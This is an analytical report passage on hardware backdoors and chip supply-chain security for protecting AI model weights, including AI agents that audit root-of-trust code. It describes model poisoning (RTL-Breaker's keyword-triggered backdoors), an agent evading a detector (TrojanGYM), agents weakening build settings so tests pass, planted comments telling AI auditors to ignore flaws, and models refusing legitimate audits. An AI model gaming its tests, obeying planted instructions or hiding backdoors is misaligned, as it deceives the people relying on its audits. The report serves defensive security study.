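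Each check compares one stage with the stage before it, so it can't find a backdoor already present in the earlier stage. For example, if a purchased design block contains a backdoor, the chip will still match its layout.

Design software has become a bigger concern because engineers now use language models to write circuit code. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) reviews an attack called RTL-Breaker, in which someone plants poisoned examples in public collections of circuit code. A model trained on them writes normal circuits unless a request contains a certain rare keyword, in which case it adds a backdoor. The code is still valid and can pass the usual functional checks. One defence, which cleans the training data and screens requests, reduced the attack's success rate only to 33%. Another brought it close to zero,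 but assumes the keyword is in a part of the request that doesn't affect what the circuit should do.

### Why testing rarely finds a trigger

Suppose a backdoor opens when a 64-bit field contains one secret value. The field has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible values. A tester who tries a billion a second needs 585 years to try them all, and has a 0.17% chance of finding the right one in the first year.

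A thousand such testers working in parallel would finish in seven months, so finding a 64-bit trigger isn't completely impractical. But the attacker can lengthen the trigger to 80 bits by adding just a few gates, and the same thousand testers would then need about 38,000 years.

A billion tests a second is also optimistic for a limiter. A 1 Gbit/s port can deliver about 16 million eight-byte values a second, so trying every 64-bit value on one device would take about 37,000 years. The trigger could also be a sequence of events or a timer that runs out after a year in service.

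Testers also have to notice the payload. Yang and colleagues point out that most ordinary software runs the same way whether or not the processor has given it extra privileges, so a test could trigger their backdoor and still pass. A violation is easier to notice in a limiter, because a tester can measure whether more data comes out than the rule allows.

### A2 and changes to doping

Yang and colleagues built a digital trigger to compare with their A2 trigger, and it needed 91 cells, the standard blocks from which designers assemble digital circuits. A2 does the same job with a capacitor, which stores electric charge, and a few transistors, in about the space of one larger cell.

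Whenever a chosen wire changes value, a little charge flows into the capacitor. Charge also leaks out constantly, so the capacitor stays almost empty in normal use. If the wire switches fast enough, the capacitor fills after roughly ten changes and sets off the payload. When the switching stops, the charge leaks away within microseconds and the trigger resets.

The team had this circuit manufactured inside the OR1200, an open-source processor. They connected its trigger to a wire that signals division by zero, which ordinary programs rarely do many times in a row. A program that divided by zero in a loop gained full control of the processor. The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100°C, and five benchmark programs never set it off. The trigger used at most about half a microwatt, while the processor used 16 to 24 milliwatts when running programs, so measuring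 the chip's power consumption would not reveal it.

The attacker in this scenario works at the foundry and has only the finished layout. Logic cells usually fill 60 to 70% of a layout, and much of the rest contains filler cells that do nothing, so the attacker can replace some filler with the trigger.

Yang and colleagues designed the chip's layout themselves, so they already knew which wire to use. A foundry would have to identify the wire from the layout, which they believe is possible but didn't demonstrate under a real foundry's conditions.

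Chip designers can make backdoors harder to insert by leaving less free space in the layout and protecting important wires. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 designers in total, tried to secure layouts for a 7-nanometre process, and three attackers tried to insert backdoors. The paper found that even highly optimised layouts kept some weaknesses the attackers could exploit. Careful layout helps but doesn't remove the need to inspect the finished chip.

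Becker (2013) presented a backdoor that adds no parts to a chip. Chip makers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Using the wrong type of dopant in an existing transistor can fix a signal permanently at 0 or 1. Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans* reports that the team tried this on the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The altered chip's wiring looks legitimate, even when an inspector compares the chip with a clean one.

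Less than a year after dopant-level backdoors were described as undetectable, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that they could be detected. They made a chip using the same principle and told its dopant types apart with an electron microscope or an ion beam. This inspection is expensive. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching the doped layers costs 16 times as much as stopping at the metal wiring.

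A doping change can also only alter existing transistors, so it's hard to give it a complicated trigger. If the change fixed a signal at 0 or 1 in a limiter's counter, ordinary tests would probably detect it. The same kind of change is more dangerous in a random number generator, whose output can look random even when an attacker can predict it.

### The ProASIC3 dispute

These demonstrations show that an attacker could build such a backdoor, but not that anyone has used one. The best-known claim to have found one in a commercial chip concerns the ProASIC3, an FPGA used in military and industrial equipment. The chip would otherwise suit a limiter because it stores its configuration internally, without the exposed memory chip that let Red Balloon defeat Cisco's trust anchor. Its maker, Actel, which later became part of Microsemi, claimed that nobody could read the configuration back out.

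*Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012) describes tests of undocumented commands on the JTAG port of an Actel flash-based FPGA. One command required a 128-bit key, which Skorobogatov and Woods recovered in about a day by measuring tiny variations in the chip's power consumption. The key unlocked functions that could read the configuration and rewrite protected memory. They found the same feature in Actel's other flash-based FPGA families, and no update can remove it because it is in the silicon.

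They argued that the feature was deliberate, because it was part of the chip's security scheme and Actel's own design software contained traces of it. Microsemi replied that it had designed no feature to bypass the user's security. In its statement, quoted in DecryptedTech's *Microsemi Responds To Claims Of a Backdoor In Their FPGA Products*, the company described an internal factory test mode that is disabled in all shipped devices. It said that after a customer has programmed the chip, only someone with the customer's passcode can enter this mode.

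Skorobogatov writes in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi later confirmed to him that he had found the factory test interface. Actel therefore built the function deliberately, most likely for testing, and there is no evidence that the company meant to spy on its customers. But the passcode is weaker protection than Microsemi implied, since Skorobogatov and Woods report extracting the passcode too.

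Many readers thought the researchers had caught China sabotaging an American chip. Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, quoted an early description that said the chip was made in China and had a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer". Skorobogatov denies claiming that China put it there, and traces of the backdoor in Actel's software suggest that the designer added it, not the foundry. The early description came from a letter that also asked for funding to test more chips, and Woods's company owned the scanning technique, so the researchers stood to gain from a striking result.

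For someone protecting model weights, who can use the function matters more than why the maker included it. An attacker with the key and access to the JTAG port could replace the limiter's circuit, so the owner has to close off that port whatever the maker intended.

### The Supermicro dispute

The most famous allegation has less evidence behind it. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the chips had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. According to the magazine, the chips were connected to the management controller, which would have been a sensible choice because it has so much control over a server.

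Apple, Amazon and Supermicro firmly denied Bloomberg's story about malicious chips on Supermicro boards. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its anonymous sources and published a longer version of the story in 2021, but nobody has produced one of the chips for independent examination.

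Such an attack is technically plausible, and a secrecy order might prevent a company from confirming it. But a single altered board would be enough to prove it, and nobody has shown one publicly in the years since. The report is therefore weak evidence of how common such attacks are.

Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues wrote in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014) that nobody had yet reported a malicious hardware modification in practice, so they evidently didn't count the ProASIC3. There is still no well-documented public case of a foundry adding a backdoor to a customer's chip. That is some reassurance for ordinary buyers, but few people look for such changes, and a state that had succeeded in making one would keep quiet.

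### Comparing finished chips with their design files

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is the main public experiment on finding such changes. It used four real chips from successive manufacturing generations. Engineers label these generations in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for finer structures. One team introduced ten differences, at random positions, between each chip and its design file. Because the chips already existed, the team altered the design files, which creates the same mismatch as altering the silicon. The other team had to find the differences.

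Four of the ten differences on each chip were additional logic cells in places where the file showed only filler. The other six were cells replaced by a different type, such as a NOR gate in place of a NAND gate. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
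| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Missed changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Time to take the images | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Time to run the software | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every added cell and every change on the three older chips. There were 517 false alarms, 161 of them caused by dust or debris. This number is manageable, because at a minute each, an engineer could check even the 360 false alarms on the 28 nm chip in six hours. Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* adds that working in a clean room should improve the results, and that machine learning might find the changes the team missed.

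The researchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip until a scanning electron microscope could image the cells, a process that destroys the chip. Software then matched thousands of image tiles to the coordinates in the design file, checked for vertical connections where there should only be filler, and compared each logic cell with a reference cell of the same type.

The method therefore requires a complete design file that the owner trusts. Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is clean and that the danger comes from manufacture or transport. The images cover only the layer containing the cells, so the method could miss a change confined to the wiring above. It could also miss a change in doping unless the inspector used a technique like Sugawara's.

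Visual inspection may be able to find A2, although Yang and colleagues doubted it because A2's gate looks almost identical to all the others. An inspector with the design file only has to notice a gate where there should be filler. Puschner's team found all 16 changes of that kind. They didn't test A2 itself, so this is encouraging evidence rather than proof.

An inspector without a design file can compare the suspect chip with a trusted one. The University of Florida's *Trojan Scanner* (2021) describes this approach and gives imaging times from under a minute to almost 31 days for a 1.5 mm square chip made with a 130 nm process. The time depends on the magnification, the resolution and how long the microscope spends on each point. A trusted chip is hard to find, because one from the same foundry may contain the same backdoor.

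### Choosing and inspecting a limiter's chip

Because a limiter doesn't need a modern chip, the owner could have one made at 90 or 65 nm, where Puschner's team missed nothing. Knechtel and colleagues propose something similar for large processors assembled from several pieces of silicon, called chiplets. A trusted factory would use older technology to make the base that connects the chiplets, with monitors to check the traffic between them. Knechtel's team reports that this monitoring slows the processor by about 4% on average. They also warn that a malicious chiplet in an AI accelerator might try to steal weights as they pass between chiplets, a threat researchers have hardly studied.

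With an open design, every inspector has the file needed for the comparison, and outsiders can also look for a backdoor in the source code. However, an attacker at the foundry can use the same design to identify the right wires. For a limiter, the benefits outweigh this risk, since a capable attacker could probably work out such a small circuit anyway. The published design must be complete, though, and the one for T-Head's C910 is not.

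A standard FPGA is cheaper than a custom chip, but its maker is unlikely to give customers the full layout. However, the foundry doesn't know which circuit the owner will load, so it would struggle to plant a backdoor in the byte counter. The ports that load the configuration would be a better target because they are the same for every customer.

Since imaging destroys the chip, an owner can only inspect a sample. If the foundry has changed the master pattern for all the chips, inspecting one may be enough. But somebody might swap only a few chips on the way to the customer. If 5 of 100 chips are bad, inspecting 10 at random gives a 42% chance of including at least one bad chip, and inspecting 50 gives a 97% chance. At 36 hours each, 50 chips would occupy one microscope for 75 days, which is reasonable for a company with a few dozen limiters guarding very valuable weights. The owner must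 choose the sample after delivery, so that the supplier can't know which chips will be inspected.

The owner can also make a trigger harder to send. If a separate device encrypts all data on its way into the limiter, and another decrypts it on the far side, an intruder on the servers can't choose the bits the limiter receives. The intruder could still use packet sizes and timing as a trigger. Restarting the limiter every day, with an empty bucket, would reset a hidden timer unless the timer keeps its value without power.

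Another idea is to put the detector on the chip itself, which *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) proposes for backdoors like A2. This may work against an individual insider, but a malicious foundry could sabotage the detector because it makes that too.

### When a state controls a supplier

Thiergart and colleagues assume attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with access to infrastructure that a state has built over decades. Their countermeasures include using diverse suppliers, inspecting for tampering and counterfeits, and screening developers. How well such measures work depends on which supplier the state controls.

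If the state controls only the foundry, the owner of a limiter is fairly well protected. If the chip is made on an older process, inspectors who compare a random sample with a trusted design file will probably find an added or replaced cell. The state would have to use something less visible, such as a doping change, and give up a complicated trigger. It would also need someone inside the protected network to send stolen weights through the limiter.

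Imaging does not help if the state controls the company that designs the chip or one of its purchased blocks, because the backdoor is in the reference file too. The owner has to examine the source code, perhaps with AI tools that search it for backdoors, or write the code from scratch. Writing it from scratch is realistic for a token bucket but not for a server processor or an AI accelerator.

The owner can do little against a malicious maker of finished FPGAs except restrict access to the configuration ports and use a second device from an unrelated supplier. Yang and colleagues recommend that trusted circuits monitor untrusted ones, and a second limiter in series does this. But a backdoor can be a kill switch that blocks all traffic, in which case only a spare of a different design helps.

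## AI agents auditing open root-of-trust designs

An owner who doesn't trust a chip's designer has to examine the source code, which is possible only if the designer publishes or shares it. Three projects publish code for roots of trust, the components at the start of secure boot and attestation. Caliptra is a block that chip makers build into data-centre chips. OpenTitan is a separate security chip, already used in Chromebooks. OpenPRoT is firmware for a chip that checks the firmware of a server's other parts before letting them start.

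In November 2026, MacDonald and colleagues reported that AI agents had audited all three projects and that the projects' maintainers had confirmed 64 of the findings. Flaws in such components could expose model weights, because a false attestation report may be enough to obtain the key that decrypts them.

### How Mjolnir searches a project

The agents belong to a system called Mjolnir, which prompts one ordinary language model to do several jobs. Mjolnir differs from a general bug finder mainly in how much information about the project it gives the model.

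An AI agent auditing a security chip needs a description of the chip's coding conventions, because some deliberate code looks like a mistake. OpenTitan's boot firmware stores "true" and "false" as the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1D4 instead of 1 and 0. These differ in eight bits, so an attacker who flips a single bit with a voltage glitch can't turn a refusal into an approval. The firmware also checks some values twice in a row, in case a glitch makes the processor skip the first check. Without a description of this convention, an agent may report the second check as a mistake or overlook a place where it is missing.

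Mjolnir has five stages:

1. One agent reads the project's documentation and build files. It summarises the start-up sequence, the inputs each part may trust and the deliberate oddities. Every later agent receives this summary and a threat model of at most 90 lines, which lists what the chip must protect and against which attacks.
2. A separate agent reads each source file and reports possible flaws. It can look up related code in other files and send questions to the first agent.
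3. Another agent merges reports that have the same cause.
4. A reviewer agent rejects weak reports. It has to assume that any code it can't find is safe, and it may call a flaw exploitable only if it can trace each step of the argument in the source code.
5. For each surviving report, an agent tries to write a test that triggers the flaw. It uses the project's own tools, such as Caliptra's software model of its hardware or a simulator for RTL. The reviewer then examines the test and its output.

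An agent could produce a convincing test by weakening the code it is supposed to test. An automatic check therefore does not mark a test as verified if the agent changed anything other than test code. One gap is that the check counts build files as test code, so an agent could switch off a protection through a build setting. MacDonald and colleagues did not examine every test by hand, and they treat a successful test as evidence rather than proof.

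### What the scans found and cost

Of the 64 confirmed findings, 37 concern Caliptra's runtime firmware, the part that handles requests after start-up. They came from nine scans, three with each of three models. The team did not merge duplicates across scans, so there are fewer than 37 separate bugs. For instance, the 24 confirmed findings from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cover about 16 separate issues.

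The other 27 came from single scans of five further targets with the same model.

| Target | Lines of code | Findings after review | Confirmed | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra: firmware for its control unit | 12,800 | 10 | 9 | $113.89 |
| Caliptra: code that derives identities for other components | 14,300 | 0 | 0 | $39.36 |
| OpenTitan: first replaceable boot stage | 1,300 | 3 | 3 | $47.34 |
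| OpenTitan: top level of the chip's RTL | 23,500 | 5 | 5 | $146.16 |
| OpenPRoT: platform services | 7,800 | 11 | 10 | $60.46 |
| Total | 59,700 | 29 | 27 | $407.21 |

The model therefore cost about $15 per confirmed finding. This excludes the maintainers' time, which probably costs more. If a maintainer earning $100 an hour spent one hour on each of the 29 reports, the cost per confirmed finding would rise to about $122, not including the cost of any fixes.

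The choice of model also makes a large difference. On Caliptra's runtime firmware, a scan with Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $180 and left 8 findings on average. Gemini 4 Argon costs more per token but read much less text, so a scan cost $31, and it left about 23 findings. Maintainers checked a sample of 12 of Argon's findings and confirmed 10.

MacDonald and colleagues also tried a much simpler and even cheaper method, giving Flash one file at a time with the threat model and a general request to look for vulnerabilities. This cost less than $5 per scan and left 33 findings, possibly with duplicates. Maintainers checked 12 of these and confirmed 9. Mjolnir's advantage is therefore the time it saves maintainers, not a low price per bug. With Flash, it produced no false alarms on the runtime firmware, and most of its findings came with a working test. An attacker who doesn't mind false alarms could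 use the cheaper method.

Four of the five authors did this work at Google, which makes the Gemini models, and one is now affiliated with Caliptra. The maintainers who judged the runtime findings didn't know which system or model had produced them, which reduces the risk of bias.

### Known bugs that the scans missed

To estimate how many bugs Mjolnir misses, the team ran it on an old version of Caliptra's core firmware containing 34 security bugs that developers later fixed. All the fixes came after March 2026, when the training data of both Gemini models ended, so the models are unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

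| Type of known bug | Number | Found with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Found with Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an entry in the public vulnerability database | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Fixed without such an entry | 22 | 6 | 12 |
| Missing hardening, such as failure to erase a secret | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 10 | 17 |

The best of the simpler methods found 7 with Flash and 12 with Argon. Mjolnir did best on the published flaws. The first row may slightly overstate its performance, because an early prototype of Mjolnir originally discovered one of those five flaws, the missing permission check in Caliptra's command handling.

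Both models missed ten of the 22 bugs in the second row. Most of those ten involved rules in an outside standard or hardware settings that must survive a restart. For example, neither scan reported that the firmware accepted a disk-encryption key with two identical halves, which a US government standard forbids. An agent that starts from a single file can easily miss a rule that isn't in the code.

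The reviewer also discarded real bugs. With Flash, the file-reading agents found 18 of the 34 bugs, but the reviewer dismissed 8 of those as false or not exploitable. With Argon, it dismissed only 2 of 19. The reviewer running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 was far stricter on the runtime firmware, removing 97% of the reports and leaving an average of one finding per scan.

Strict review of reported flaws suits maintainers who have little time and can issue an update later. It is a poor choice for boot ROM or RTL that is about to be manufactured, because a missed flaw may last as long as the chip, while a false alarm takes somebody an hour to check. People should therefore also read the dismissed reports before they approve a design.

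Results also varied between identical scans. Five scans of the runtime firmware with Flash left 25 separate issues, of which 16 appeared in only one scan and 3 in all five. Ecologists have a formula for estimating how many species a series of surveys missed, based on how many they saw only once or twice. If *f*₁ issues appeared in exactly one of *n* scans and *f*₂ in exactly two, the number still unseen is at least roughly

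((*n* − 1)/*n*) · *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 0.8 · 16² / (2 · 5) ≈ 20

By this estimate, the five scans found little more than half of the issues the model could detect. The figure is rough because the team matched issues by their location in the code, and some issues found in only one scan may be false alarms. It also leaves out bugs that this model would never detect.

### Why a confirmed bug may not be an attack

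MacDonald and colleagues count a bug as confirmed if an attacker's input can violate one of the project's security goals, or if the code omits a protection that the threat model requires. Neither requires breaking into a real chip. OpenAI's 948 Linux flaws, which cost about $1,270 each, met a stricter standard because each one gave full control of a machine.

A missing protection is often harmless by itself. If OpenTitan's firmware checks a value only once, an attacker still has to glitch the chip at exactly the right moment. A secret left in memory helps an attacker only if they can read that memory. Argon's reviewer dismissed two of the known hardening bugs because Caliptra's firmware gave an attacker no way to do so. Developers still have good reason to fix these omissions, because a later flaw might make them exploitable.

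The assumed attacker is also powerful. For Caliptra, the attacker controls the commands, firmware images and even fuse values that the block receives. A remote user of an AI service has no such access, but an intruder who controls the server may have some of it. Attestation is supposed to work against that intruder, so the assumption is reasonable for protecting model weights.

The tests run on software models and simulators, which can differ from the chip. In one Caliptra finding, the test reached protected hardware through a software stand-in, but two maintainers rejected the report because the real circuit blocks that access. The system can also fail to confirm a real flaw, such as a missing defence against voltage glitches, which no software test can cause in a chip.

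Two or more expert reviewers examined 56 of the findings on Caliptra's runtime firmware, including some from the simpler methods. Pairs of reviewers agreed only 51% of the time, which was no better than chance. The main reviewer rejected 15 of the 56 and the second rejected 32, because the second gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw alone. The team then settled the 26 disputes by checking the source code, and accepted 20 as real bugs. Six of Flash's 24 confirmed findings depend on those decisions. If all disputed cases were excluded, 18 of Flash's 18 remaining findings would be confirmed.

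The 64 findings are therefore better evidence that AI can find code worth fixing than that the chips had 64 exploitable flaws. MacDonald and colleagues are withholding the details until the projects release fixes, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious each finding is.

### Searching the circuit itself

Maintainers confirmed all five findings in OpenTitan's RTL, and each had a working test. The scan covered the chip's top level, which connects its blocks, and parts such as the flash memory controller. Five bugs from one scan are too few to establish a reliable success rate, but all five were previously unknown, and a factory would otherwise copy them into every chip.

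Earlier tools also missed such errors. For *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018; conference version 2019), researchers worked with industry experts to insert real-world bugs into the RTL of two processors. Some of these bugs were very hard to detect with leading commercial verification tools, even though software running on the chip could exploit them. The paper calls such bugs HardFails. Many of the later AI studies use designs from Hack@DAC, a competition in which teams look for bugs deliberately planted in a chip design.

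*Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent account of these competitions. The team searched altered versions of OpenTitan with simulation, formal verification, automatic checks for suspicious code, random testing and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Simulation revealed that debugging functions remained available in a production chip. Information-flow analysis showed that software could read parts of an encryption key.

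The paper gives three examples of bugs found with GPT-4o. One was a setting that disabled a defence against attackers who measure the chip's power use. The other two were in a block that computes message authentication codes, and one of them exposed its secret key. Formal verification also found the two bugs in that block. GPT-4o was still useful, because it needed less preparation than a proof and also suggested properties to check. But the model dates from 2024, and the study does not compare success rates, so it is weak evidence of how today's models would rank against other methods.

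Paria and colleagues advise treating every AI report as a candidate finding until a simulation or formal tool confirms it. An AI-written property can be valid code and still test the wrong thing. Their workflow made the model's task easier by giving it the block's interfaces and secrets, the access rules, and the results of failed tests.

*SecureRAG-RTL* (Hasan, Airehenbuwa et al., 2026) measured the effect of extra information more directly, using 14 flawed designs based on a 2021 competition. The researchers had inserted some of the flaws themselves. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each found 7 flaws without extra information. When the researchers added relevant entries from a public catalogue of hardware weaknesses, their system detected all 14.

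Competition designs are an easier test than new ones because searchers know there are flaws, and the unaltered design is often public. MacDonald and colleagues cite a 2026 study, AttackonCTF, in which language models could detect planted bugs by comparing code instead of reasoning about security. That shortcut doesn't work for a mistake that was in the original design, so Mjolnir's five RTL findings are stronger evidence than most competition results.

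Few of these studies test designs that have no flaws. Santana, Gyaase and Zheng (2026) did so in *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs*. They gave Microsoft Copilot 32 small circuits, 27 with a known type of flaw and 5 without. Copilot looked for flaws, wrote tests and repaired the circuits that failed. It reported at least one vulnerability in each of the five sound circuits, often because the circuit lacked an access control it didn't need.

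The headline result, 27 passes out of 32, looks much better than this, but a pass meant that the circuit satisfied tests Copilot had written itself. Those tests were the weakest part of its work. Some did not reset the circuit between steps, so one step affected the next. The 27 passes were 24 flawed circuits and 3 of the sound ones that Copilot had wrongly called vulnerable.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real chip, where most parts are sound. If a design has 100 modules, two of them flawed, a tool that flags all 100 misses nothing but doesn't help engineers decide where to look. Copilot received no description of what each circuit was supposed to do, and Santana and colleagues partly blame this for its unnecessary repairs. Mjolnir provides such a description, and its false alarms increased when the team removed the threat model.

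### Repairing a circuit

Finding a flaw before manufacture helps only if someone repairs it correctly. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents using 417 past repairs from six open hardware projects. The agent receives a written bug report and the whole project, and a simulation checks its repair. Because the report already describes the fault, the test doesn't measure whether agents can find flaws themselves.

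The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, repaired 70.7% of the 417 bugs, including 15 of 16 in Caliptra and 157 of 245 in OpenTitan. All the agents failed to repair 45 of the bugs. The average cost per attempt ranged from $0.10 to $1.81, depending on the model. The original fixes had been public for some time, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

Agents often changed the module where the error became visible instead of the one that caused it. In other cases they found the right place but repaired only one side of an exchange between two circuits. They also corrected RTL without updating the chip's register description file, which the project uses to generate other code.

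A partial repair to a security chip is dangerous because it may pass the test while leaving another route to the same secret open. Cui and colleagues tested mostly ordinary malfunctions, and their simulations checked the reported behaviour but not whether an attacker could get around the repair. A person should therefore review AI-written repairs to a root of trust, and the project should scan the repaired version again.

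### VeriChat and a planted backdoor

Testing is unlikely to hit a backdoor's trigger by chance, but an agent that reads the source code doesn't have to guess it. A comparison with an 80-bit secret value is as visible in the code as a comparison with an 8-bit one.

Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *VeriChat* on a small circuit from the AES encryption standard. They added a backdoor that leaks a secret key, one bit at a time, through a status-light output after receiving three particular bytes in succession. Their AI assistant, VeriChat, first noted that the circuit had seven more one-bit storage cells than it should need. It then wrote a simulation that sent the exact trigger and recorded the key. On its third attempt, it also produced a formal check that showed the leak.

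The backdoor was easy to recognise because its signals had names such as "trojan_armed" and "leak_bit_cnt". A real attacker would choose innocent-looking names and might disguise the trigger as part of a normal function. The backdoor's trigger was also so short that a chip processing 100 million random bytes a second would set it off about six times a second. Ordinary testing of a finished chip could therefore have revealed the backdoor if somebody had watched the light.

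Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* points out that the same team designed, planted and found the backdoor in the VeriChat demonstration. The demonstration shows that the tools work together on a known example, but it doesn't measure how often they find backdoors that VeriChat's developers haven't seen.

Attackers can also use AI to hide their changes. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) describes TrojanGYM, a system in which an AI agent rewrites a backdoor until a detector no longer flags it. The backdoors evaded detection in 83% of cases. The detector was a neural network based on patterns, so a careful reading of the code might have caught more of them. But an attacker who knows which AI auditor a project uses could test a backdoor against it before submitting the code.

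### Who gains from open code

Defenders have the advantage of going first, because they can correct any part of a chip, including the boot ROM, until it goes into manufacture. Three root-of-trust projects already run Mjolnir on proposed changes, and it scanned more than 800 changes in four months. Defenders also know what the design is supposed to do, and that knowledge improved results in several of these studies.

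After the chips ship, attackers can scan the same code for as long as the chips are in use. Mjolnir is public, and it can run on open-weight models on an attacker's own computer, where no AI company can see the search. Separate searches may well find the same flaw, as Google's and Anthropic's models did with the network-boot bug in server firmware.

Repeated scans before manufacture leave fewer flaws for attackers to find. If each scan independently has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw, five scans miss it 33% of the time and twenty miss it about 1% of the time. Twenty scans of each of the five targets that Mjolnir scanned only once would cost about $8,100 in total, which is little for a company about to manufacture a chip.

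Repeating an audit with the same model won't find a flaw that the model can't recognise. Changing from Flash to Argon raised the number of known bugs found from 10 to 17, and an attacker may search years later with a better model. Defenders can use that model too, but by then they can repair only the replaceable firmware.

Publishing a fix can put existing chips at greater risk. When an open project corrects its RTL for the next version, anyone can compare the two versions and find the flaw in the old one. A project can delay publishing the details, as MacDonald and colleagues have done, but it can't hide the correction forever without giving up open development.

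Keeping the source secret doesn't solve this. If an attacker steals the code, they can scan it, as can the vendor, but independent researchers and most customers can't. Knechtel and colleagues report that language models trained on a company's private designs could reproduce sensitive circuits for their users. Secrecy does slow down attackers who have only the finished product, but the product's owner has to trust that the vendor searched its own code well.

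AI also lowers the skill an attacker needs. According to Knechtel and colleagues, participants with little hardware experience used AI agents in a global competition to find flaws and insert serious backdoors. Safeguards in the models may not stop this. Knechtel and colleagues also describe an experiment in which models refused legitimate security audits that used words such as "Trojan" but helped with attacks the researchers had worded as routine design work. Mjolnir met only 11 refusals in 22 scans. This helps defenders, but it suggests that attackers using the same tool would also meet few refusals.

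Someone who proposes a change to an open project could add a comment that tells an AI auditor to ignore a flaw. MacDonald and colleagues assume that the code contains no such instructions, and they acknowledge that this may be false when the contributor is a stranger. A project that stopped reviewing changes by hand because Mjolnir had approved them would therefore add a new weakness. Companies that send unpublished designs to an outside AI provider also have to trust that provider with the code.

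Someone building an upload limiter can publish the design with little risk, because scanning it thoroughly beforehand is cheap. At the cost per line of the OpenTitan RTL scan, scanning 2,000 lines would cost about $12, so the builder could afford a hundred scans with several models. The owner of a server processor usually can't scan its design, because the maker rarely publishes the code.

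## AI analysis of closed firmware and finished products

Most makers of processors, network devices and management controllers don't publish their source code, so an outside attacker has only the device itself or its compiled firmware, which is a long list of machine instructions. AI models can already find flaws in compiled firmware, though this costs more than finding them in source code. Secrets inside a finished chip are harder to reach, because an attacker has to measure the chip first.

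### Ten embedded network stacks

A TCP/IP stack is the software that lets a device communicate over a network, and a limiter built on a microcontroller might include one from an outside supplier. In November 2026 the security company Forescout published a study of ten such stacks, some available only in compiled form.

Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* describes how Forescout combined Claude models with existing security tools. Code scanners first looked for suspicious patterns, using 32 rules the researchers had drawn from their earlier investigations. AI agents then judged whether an attacker could reach the suspect code and exploit it. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw, with researchers guiding it where necessary.

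The search produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99, of which 66 were new. Just over half of the new flaws were rated high or critical in severity. The other 33 were among 82 known flaws that the team used for comparison, so the system missed 60% of the known flaws. It did best on memory errors in code that handles network traffic and worse on mistakes in logic or design, such as predictable values that should be random. A missing permission check, like those in the firmware of Caliptra and AMD's Versal chips, is also a logic error, so this method might well overlook it.

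The models cost about $1,200 to $2,300, or $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours* repeats a lower figure from the study, $2.58 per finding. This is the $935 cost of inspecting the code divided by all 362 findings, including duplicates and false alarms. It also leaves out about 80 hours of validation, which at $100 an hour would cost $8,000, several times as much as the models.

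Forescout compares its 90 hours, ten of them automated, with roughly nine months of manual code analysis for Project Memoria, its investigation of 14 stacks in 2020 and 2021. Geller's *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (2026) makes the same comparison in its headline. The comparison is unfair because seven of the ten stacks had already been part of Project Memoria, the scanning rules came from past research, and the 90 hours exclude building the system. The greater concern is that an attacker who already had such a system could search another stack in days.

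### What the missing source code costs

Compiling a program discards the names and structure that make source code readable. HackerNoon's *Claude Can Code. Can It Detect Backdoors in Binaries?* explains that compilers also merge functions and reorder instructions to make the program faster. An analyst has to reconstruct readable code from the result, and mistakes in the reconstruction can look like flaws in the program.

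In Forescout's study, automated inspection of compiled targets cost about six times as much as inspection of source code and took roughly twice as long. Source inspection averaged less than $100 per stack ($935 for ten), so inspecting a compiled stack would cost under $600, which wouldn't deter a serious attacker. But these figures cover only automated inspection. Validation is probably more expensive too, because compiled targets produce more false alarms.

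The Infosecurity Magazine opinion article *Open Source is the Tip of the Iceberg* argues that closed code has more undiscovered flaws because fewer people have examined it, and that AI is about to expose them. It cites a 2025 Verizon report in which attacks through flaws in devices such as firewalls and remote-access gateways rose eightfold in a year. Most of these devices have closed firmware. The rise is good evidence that secrecy was already a weak defence, but poor evidence about AI, because the attacks came before the current models.

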